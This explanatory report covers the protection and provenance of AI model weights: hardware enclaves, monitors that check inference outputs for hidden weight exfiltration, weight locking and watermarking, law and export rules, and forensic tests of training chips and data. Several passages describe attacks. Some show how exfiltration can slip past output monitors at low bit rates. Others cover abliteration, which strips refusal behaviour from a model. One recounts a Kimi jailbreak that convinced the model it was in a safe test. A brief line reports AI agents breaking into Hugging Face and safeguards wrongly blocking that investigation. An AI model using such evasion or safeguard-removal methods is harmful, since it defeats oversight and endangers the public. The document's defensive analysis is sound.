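Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware first sends the owner of the weights a signed report of the software it is running, and the owner releases the decryption key only if that software is an approved version. This partly answers the critic's objection about landlords, because an administrator at the cloud company can't read the weights even though she controls the rest of the machine.

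RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes time, and engineers find it harder to investigate faults in a system they can't look inside. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights.

For SL5, RAND wants weights kept on a network with no outside connection, except where a service needs them to answer customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with links that physically carry data in only one direction, and says that builders could start with proven technology. This reverses the 2024 verdict less than it seems to, because the design needs fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency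 response and pilot projects. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks and serves millions of people could hardly work that way.

### Checking the answers

A commercial model has to send out answers, however tightly the company caps its traffic. An attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers by changing the wording too slightly for a customer to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a check based on how models choose words.

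A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice and should nearly always get the same token. If an attacker has changed the wording to carry a hidden message, some of the tokens won't match.

They would match every time if computers were perfectly consistent, but different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, so a close choice between two tokens can go either way. An attacker can hide a little information in those close choices. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity with the largest model they tested, which had 30 billion weights. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out about a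 terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then, the model might be out of date.

Compression would also weaken this result. If the terabyte holds one byte per weight and the thief can compress each weight to 1.15 bits, the 200 days would shrink to about 29. The defender would still have weeks to find the intruder.

A server can check a finished text three to ten times faster than it can write one, according to Rinberg and colleagues. Checking every answer would therefore add a modest amount of computing, roughly 10 to 33 per cent, and a company could reduce this by checking only a sample.

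A busy service produces so many answers that a test with even a small chance of a false alarm on each one would raise them constantly. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that accumulates evidence across answers and keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs. Some attackers who knew the seed still escaped notice for 250 answers by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the full Mistral file would take 280 trillion tokens, which is far too slow for stealing a large model. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and whoever had the key could decrypt a copy of the weights stolen by some other route.

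The check covers only the model's answers, so it can't detect someone who carries the weights out on a disk, or a customer who uses the model's genuine answers to train an imitation.

### Tying weights to chips

Some proposals would make leaked weights unusable, on the assumption that leaks will happen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes "model locking" in its plan for a worldwide pause on dangerous training. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips on an approved list could decrypt them. A thief could still copy the file but could run the model only on those chips.

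This would give the weights some of the properties of a physical object. The number of copies that people could use at once would depend on the number of approved chips, which a regulator can count. A developer could send the encrypted file to a hospital or bank that won't let its data leave the building, and still decide where the model runs.

The lock protects the weights only while they are encrypted. If one attacker reads them out of one approved chip, the resulting file works on any suitable hardware, and every other lock becomes irrelevant. The scheme therefore needs chips that can withstand an expert with a laboratory and plenty of time. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms that need hardware changes are not ready to deploy. A lock also could not apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

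Brown and colleagues prefer a cheaper measure that works after a theft. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights that don't affect the model's answers but form a recognisable pattern, called a forensic watermark. If each recipient's copy has a different pattern, the developer can trace a leaked file to the recipient whose copy it was. Meta might have been able to identify the researcher responsible for its leak this way. Watermarking can't recover a leaked file, but the prospect of being identified may deter some leakers.

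### Counting copies

Even a company whose weights have never leaked has many copies of them. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 needs at least 14 H100s to fit in memory, at 80 gigabytes each, so in practice it would take two servers of eight. A company that ran the model on 10,000 H100s would have about 625 copies in use at once. It would also have backups, versions saved during training, and versions that engineers had adjusted or compressed.

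Only the owner is well placed to count copies of the weights. It can keep all the weights in a few storage systems and log each time someone makes a copy, as RAND recommends. An outsider can work out how many copies a data centre has room to run, but not how many are stored on its disks. Letting an inspector search the disks would create another way for the weights to leak.

Even a complete list of known copies doesn't rule out others. The logs may be missing some copies because a skilled intruder could have switched off logging or altered the records. The owner could search its own network for files that exactly match the original, but this would miss compressed or slightly adjusted copies, and any copies outside the network.

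An owner could get closer to a real count of copies by encrypting the weights and counting the keys. If the key exists only in a few tamper-resistant devices that record every use, a stray copy of the encrypted file matters much less, because nobody can read it. But this shows only that the weights have been safe since the system began. Training produced the weights on thousands of chips, and unless the hardware also protected them during training, someone could have copied them in readable form before they were encrypted. If a government asked a developer to prove that it held the only copy, for example as part of a treaty or the sale of a company, the developer could provide a sworn statement and many logs, but the government would still have to judge whether they were reliable.

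## Who owns model weights, and what can the law do about their spread?

A developer that discovers someone else has a copy of its weights can sue, but it has to identify which of its rights was violated. American and European law have no ownership right written for model weights, so developers rely on trade secrecy, copyright and contract. How much these help depends mostly on whether the weights are still secret.

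### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Private weights fit this definition well. The Act does not require a human author, and a developer's ordinary security measures help prove that it tried to keep the weights secret. The owner can sue the thief and anyone who uses the file with reason to know it was stolen. EU law has a similar test.

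Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. His case concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but prosecutors could use the same laws against someone who stole weights.

Trade secrecy doesn't stop a competitor from training a similar model independently, and it ends once the secret is out. In 1999 DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, spread across the internet. The DVD industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner for republishing it and won an order against him. A California appeals court overturned the order in 2004 because the information had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. After the LLaMA leak, Meta could have sued the leaker, but a stranger who downloaded the files a month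 later would have had a good defence.

### Copyright in numbers that nobody wrote

Copyright would be much more useful to developers because it survives publication and binds everyone. A novelist, for example, can sue a stranger who prints copies of a published novel. After the LLaMA weights leaked, Meta made a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub about a program that downloaded them. GitHub took the program down, but no court ruled on whether Meta had any copyright in the weights.

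Copyright may well not protect model weights. The US Copyright Office's guidance of January 2025 requires a human author, and does not normally treat writing a prompt as enough. The guidance covers AI-generated pictures and text, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to weights. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, but a program calculates the weights, so no engineer chooses their individual values.

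Copyright does not protect methods or purely functional choices, and engineers mostly choose whatever makes the model work better. A developer could argue that a photographer doesn't place every dot in a photograph either, but the photographer does choose how the picture will look. The engineers' source code is protected, but it is a separate file from the weights.

The case for owning weights is slightly stronger in Europe. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them, although the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. The EU's database right covers collections whose items are individually accessible, which describes weights poorly because a single weight means nothing by itself. The clearest copyright in a model may belong to songwriters, if the Munich court is right that weights can contain copies of song lyrics.

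### Licences and strangers

Developers that share weights usually attach a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

An American appeals court considered a similar arrangement in 1996. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disk for private use, and Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online. The court held him to the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It added that the licence would not bind somebody who found the disk in the street. Weights that leak or pass from person to person soon reach many people who, like that finder, never agreed to a licence.

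Even people who accepted the terms may not be bound by them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that weights are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. They add that federal copyright law may override a contract that only forbids copying. Another appeals court reached that conclusion in 2022, when it rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. A negotiated contract that gives one company access to secret weights is more likely to be enforceable than standard terms attached to a public download, because it can require confidentiality and payment as well as restrict copying.

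### The export rule for weights

A government can restrict the transfer of weights without deciding who owns them. The United States tried this in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the list of items that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, including any fine-tuning. That is ten times the training compute at which the EU's extra requirements begin.

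The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. A Brazilian company could therefore have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a partner in Chile.

Suppose an American developer had trained a model above the threshold. Its options would have been these:

| What the developer wants to do | Position under 4E091 |
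|---|---|
| Store the weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if it takes specified security measures |
| Send them to a German company in Germany | No licence, if that company takes the same measures |
| Send them to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Let Brazilian customers use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No licence |

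Germany was one of 18 places outside the United States whose companies received this favourable treatment. BIS planned to refuse most others by default because a single diversion could be permanent.

The last row of the table fits badly with that reasoning, since a developer that could not send its weights to one Brazilian bank could publish them for anyone to download. BIS exempted published weights for three reasons. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it judged the best published models weaker than the best private ones, and it thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small companies had built translation services on open-weight models, and independent researchers used such models to study AI safety.

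BIS also exempted private models that were no more capable than the best published one, because there would be no reason to steal a model when an equally good one could be downloaded. This was sensible, but it made the scope of the American rule depend on what other developers published. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as one that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, American developers could have exported private models trained with up to that much compute without a licence. A series of strong Chinese releases could have left 4E091 covering only a handful of models.

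Enforcement would have relied heavily on developers' honesty, because an exporter could classify its own model and send the weights abroad without passing customs.

BIS never tested any of this. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The department complained that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. These objections applied to the rule as a whole, and the one about tiers mainly concerned its chip quotas.

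4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed it, along with the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The new rule describes the old one as having "never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. The public reasons for dropping 4E091 do not address BIS's earlier argument that a diversion of weights is permanent. Dropping it may have done little harm in the short run, though, because frontier developers have commercial reasons to keep their best weights private.

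The Commerce Department had meanwhile found another way to restrict models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This requirement went further than 4E091, which had not restricted online access. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, for much the same reason as with rented chips. Anthropic could comply because the weights were on servers it controlled, but a developer that had already published its weights could not have.

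### What publication gives up

A developer that publishes its weights loses trade secret protection for them. It can still sue a large company that breaks the licence, if the licence is enforceable, and it can use trademark law against someone who sells an altered model under the original name. But it can no longer decide who runs the model or what they do with it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't keep the model's safeguards in place. One common way to remove them is abliteration. Someone gives the model harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. This takes far less computing than training a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists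 more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

Users can also jailbreak a model, or talk it out of its safeguards. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, did this to Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Over a week, its researcher interfered with the model's standing instructions and convinced it that it was in a safe test environment. Kimi then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard has an interest in making such attacks sound alarming, and private models can be vulnerable to them too, but the developer of a private model can do more about misuse. Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Moonshot can fix the copies of Kimi on its own servers, but not those that other people have downloaded.

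### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot announced a much stronger model, Kimi K3. The company said K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat some leading private models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

The Trump administration reacted angrily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*. He and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese companies of stealing from American ones through distillation. Senior officials discussed the matter at the White House but did not seriously consider banning Chinese open-weight models outright, according to a Politico report cited in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

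On 22 July, 179 American start-ups and founders urged the administration in a letter not to cut off access to foreign models. Suhail Doshi, who runs one of the companies in the group behind the letter, said a ban would make hundreds of companies close immediately. The group also argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading, and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a broader letter two days later. It began with 25 signatories, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). It soon had more than 70, including Google, and OpenAI also signed. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

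The signatories accepted that open weights carry real risks, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. As NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* summarises their case, open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms adapt a model without depending on one supplier, and let outside researchers look for flaws. The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique, distinct from unlawfully extracting a competitor's technology. Some evidence supports their argument about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, the safeguards on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

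Anthropic signed neither letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that he disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He has a point, because outsiders can find flaws in published weights, but the developer cannot fix every copy.

Shakeel Hashim argued for government action in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer. He thought the administration was wrong to focus on unfair competition, and that the danger was powerful models reaching terrorists and criminals. He preferred tighter chip controls to sanctions on Moonshot, partly because nobody knows how much of its Kimi model's ability came from distillation.

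Most people in this argument had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make either side wrong.

The start-ups were right that a ban on downloads would do little to stop criminals, who can copy the files from one another. It would mostly affect law-abiding American companies. An Entity List designation would be weaker still, because the list restricts exports to Moonshot, not downloads from it. Sanctions could go further by forbidding transactions with the company. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions law, and no court has decided whether weights qualify.

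These arguments apply to weights that are already public. According to the Huxiu article, Moonshot did not release Kimi K3's full weights until 27 July, after both letters. For more than a week after the announcement, it could still have withheld them. Pressure on a developer is most likely to work during such a period, although Washington has limited influence over a Chinese company.

The US government appears to have imposed no ban by December 2026. At the end of October, EconoTimes still described the July letter as a plea against premature limits. The November rule tightened access to the chips that train such models but did not restrict the models themselves. After 4E091 was removed, US export rules no longer had an entry written for model weights, published or private. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote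 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

If Congress or BIS tried to stop American developers from publishing weights, opponents would probably cite the First Amendment's protection of speech. The disputes over encryption in the 1990s offer a precedent of sorts. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so people needed a licence to put encryption code online or export it on a disk, though they could freely export a book containing the same code.

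Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without a firm deadline or proper review by a court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before they did. Later that year a second appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

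Weights, however, are much less like speech than source code is. An expert can read a page of code and learn how the program works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Courts also let governments regulate what a program does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, was speech, but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. A rule against publishing weights could similarly target a model's ability to help make a virus. Researchers do learn from studying published weights, so the free-speech claim isn't frivolous, but it is weaker than Bernstein's claim for source code.

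His objection to the licensing procedure applies better to weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film it must go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. Under similar rules for weights, an agency might have 30 days to persuade a judge that publication was too dangerous. If it failed, the developer could publish. A presumption of refusal like the one in 4E091 would be very hard to defend under this standard.

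Licensing publication would also affect far fewer people than the encryption rules did, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas a student could write an encryption program alone. But an American licensing rule would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights, just as the encryption rules could not stop foreigners from publishing encryption software. If the government instead tried to keep Americans from downloading Moonshot's models, those Americans could cite another Supreme Court decision of 1965, which struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

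## Can a finished model show which chips and data made it?

Once Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, it could no longer stop outsiders from searching them for clues about how it made the model. Developers often keep those details private. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public information about the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek named its training chips in its report on V3 but not in its report on the V4 models.

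On 12 November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs*. The report covers six open-weight models from four Chinese companies and uses evidence from their weights to match all six to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. The technique is called checkpoint forensics, after checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights.

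### How a chip leaves a pattern

A model's starting weights look random, but a program calculates them from a seed, so the same program, seed and settings always produce the same numbers.

A chip fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among threads, which run in parallel. The seed fixes the list of numbers that each thread generates, and the number of threads decides where those numbers go. Suppose a chip has to fill twelve positions, and thread A generates A1, A2, A3 and so on:

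| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

Only the first three positions hold the same number in both rows. Someone with the twelve numbers and the seed can therefore work out how many threads there were.

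PyTorch, the software that DePue studied, uses 2,048 threads for each of a chip's processing units when it fills a large set of weights. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists the totals:

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes most of the weights. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that never appear in the training text can keep their starting values. Most other weights keep only a faint resemblance to their starting values, but there are so many of them that the resemblance can still be detected. If the correlation between the starting and finished values of *N* weights is *r*, it is about *r* × √*N* standard deviations above the value expected by chance.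 A correlation of 0.01 would be undetectable in a hundred weights, but across 100 million weights it is 100 standard deviations above chance.

### The search and the tests

DePue did not know the seeds, so he tried roughly six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout. He then tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search, according to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. He needed this check because such a large search will find some impressive matches by luck. If chance results follow a normal distribution, six trillion tries should produce about eight that are more than seven standard deviations above the average. DePue put the best accidental match near 8 standard deviations, while the best results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

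DePue also ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the remaining 24 rows matched closely and that training had partly changed the other 8. An H100 did not reproduce the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 failed to. DePue recovered the same seed from both models, and changing it by one destroyed the matches. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested.

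DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300. Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Moonshot's K3 and K3.1-Pro match the GB200 or GB300. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models represent at most five full training runs.

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That alone is only moderate evidence, since a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8 per cent of the time. The bit-for-bit matches are much stronger evidence. The method also does not find Blackwell in every model. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the newest models it examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

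Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. By 14 November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, according to an analysis that Soha cites. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reported finding no comment from the four companies. But the weights are public and the chips can be rented, so a sceptic with some engineering skill could repeat much of the work.

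### From starting values to an export violation

Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the models bear fingerprints from training on Blackwell chips. But DePue's evidence concerns only the chips that created the starting weights. He writes that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". A developer could create the starting weights on a few new chips and then train on thousands of old ones. The inference is still reasonable because a training program normally creates the starting weights itself when it launches.

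The layouts could also have come from AMD's MI300X chip. It normally has 304 processing units, but when DePue switched off all but 148 or 152 of them, he got the same layouts as Blackwell. He then found 377 surviving values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same check could not settle the question for the other five models, but to get these layouts on AMD chips, a developer would have had to run its cluster with about half of each chip's units switched off, for no obvious reason. The MI300X is also restricted from export to China, so showing that the developers used it would do little to clear them of using restricted chips.

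The method is less useful for Hopper chips, because export law treats some of them differently even though they leave the same pattern. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* notes that the H100, H200 and H800 can't be told apart this way. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the H200 with a licence from 2026, while the H100 was restricted throughout.

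Even knowing for certain which chip was used would not prove a violation. The weights do not show where the chips were or who owned them, and Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad for most of 2026. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot both of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. The pattern in Kimi K3 is consistent with either accusation.

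DePue's estimates of how many chips were used are much weaker than his identification of the chips. He calculates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, but his wider range is 250 to 4,500. The calculation depends on the amount of training text and on chip utilisation, and he cannot determine either from the weights. His total for five training runs is about 12,000 chips, or very roughly 30,000 H100e. That is under 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and about 3 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese firms rent abroad. Either smuggled or rented chips could have supplied that much computing power, so his total does little to narrow those estimates.

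Developers can also avoid leaving the pattern. In February 2026 an American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its next model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek released V4-Flash with hundreds of telltale rows intact, which suggests it did not know about them. DePue did not find the pattern in the later V4.1-Flash, but that does not show that DeepSeek removed it.

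A developer could remove this pattern with little effort by overwriting the unused rows and rearranging the rest of the network in ways that do not affect its answers. It could also plant a false pattern, since software can imitate the thread layout of any chip. Checkpoint forensics is therefore most convincing for models released before November 2026, because their developers had no reason to expect the test.

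### Text that a model can recite

Weights can also reveal text a model was trained on. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token. If a model gives each correct token a 99 per cent chance, it will reproduce the whole passage about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If it gives each a 50 per cent chance, it will do so less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Even a 1 per cent chance of reproducing 50 tokens of ordinary prose is therefore hard to explain unless the model was trained on them.

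The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of reproducing such passages for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta, which went ahead on the basis that Meta had trained on his books. A low score is therefore no evidence that a developer left a book out of its training data.

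A high score does not show which copy the developer used. Fans quote Harry Potter all over the web, so a model could learn many passages without training on the book file. If a model reproduced long stretches of a rarely quoted book, that would be better evidence that the developer had the whole text.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Most authors, like Kadrey, have written books that the model cannot reproduce word for word. Researchers have tried to help them with membership tests, which use how well a model predicts a text to judge whether that text was in its training data. A model predicts clichés well whether or not they were in its training data, so better tests compare its predictions with another model's or use only the words it predicts worst.

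Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on models of up to 12 billion weights whose training data is public. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Developers typically show a model each text only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens, so one text has little effect on the weights. It can also be unclear whether a text counts as seen, because a news article that was never in the training data may share most of its sentences with an agency report that was.

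Some earlier tests seemed to work because researchers had compared old articles that were in the training data with new ones written after training, so the tests could succeed by telling old text from new. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). Simple rules that didn't use the model, such as looking for dates in the text, outperformed the published tests.

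A court would also want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a work. Suppose a novelist shows that a model predicts her book unusually well. To find out how unusual that is, she would need a second model, identical except that its training data left out her book, and nobody will spend millions of dollars to train one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that, for this reason, these tests are unsound as proof.

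They accept both recitation and planted text as evidence. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to put on its website, and keep the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the site, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one it predicts best.

This gives an exact error rate, but a string that appears once may leave no measurable trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) had to repeat long planted passages 1,000 times to detect them in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Even then, given one planted passage and one unused passage, the test picked the planted one only about three times in four. Developers also routinely remove repeated text from their training data, and planting cannot help an author whose work developers have already collected.

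### Does one model come from another?

A developer may start from another company's weights instead of random numbers. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that the name of a model's publisher does not necessarily identify everything that went into it. In November 2025, for example, users suspected that the American company Cognition had built its coding agent on a model from China's Zhipu, and Zhipu seemed to confirm it, according to Thorbecke's *How much of Silicon Valley's AI boom is powered by China's models?*. Zhipu's licence allowed this, but whether one model was built from another could decide a lawsuit over stolen weights.

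When both sets of weights are available, testing whether two models share an origin is much easier than testing whether a model was trained on a given book. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons, and rearranging them together with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random numbers, similar neurons would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. If neuron 17 in one model resembles neuron 17 in the other, and the same is true of thousands more, the models almost certainly share an origin.

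*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. The tests shuffle the order of one model's neurons many times and check whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the two models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of matching better than all of 99 shuffled ones. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They worked even after long fine-tuning, which is plausible because the directions of a model's weights change little during training, according to slides from the USC INK Lab.

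A thief could shuffle the neurons to defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another test, which first pairs neurons by their behavior. It gives no exact error rate, but it can identify individual borrowed parts. Checkpoint forensics can also date parts of a model separately. DePue found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of Hopper-era weights, with a small part that matches a B200 or B300.

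These tests detect shared starting weights, which don't prove copying. If two companies used the same common random seed on the same kind of chip, some of their starting weights could match by coincidence. An investigator should therefore check whether the models also share changes made during training.

Cruder statistics can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen, because the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer in a similar way in both models. Huawei denied it. Models with similar designs could easily show this pattern without sharing any weights, so the evidence was far weaker than a match between thousands of individual neurons.

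A model's behaviour can sometimes show where it came from. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew the model and apologised after a team in Beijing accused them of copying its model, MiniCPM. Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips that the team had scanned but never published, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

These weight comparisons cannot detect ordinary distillation, because a model trained on another's answers starts from its own random weights. They could not have settled the US government's accusation that Moonshot distilled American models. Output in which a model calls itself Claude is also weak evidence of distillation, since the model's training data may include Claude's answers from public websites.

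### Records that a developer could supply

A developer can provide much stronger evidence of how it made a model than an outsider can get from the finished weights alone. In the method proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training and records the seed, the code and the order of the data. An inspector then picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result agrees with the record.

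If a developer faked a fraction *f* of the intervals, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights has records for 1,000 intervals. Repeating the training for 30 of them would take 3 per cent of the original computing, or about $240,000 at $2 per H100-hour. If the records for a tenth of the intervals were false, the inspector would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one. But if the developer had hidden something, such as text about viruses, in just one interval, the chance would be only 3 per cent. The saved weights would take up at least 200 terabytes.

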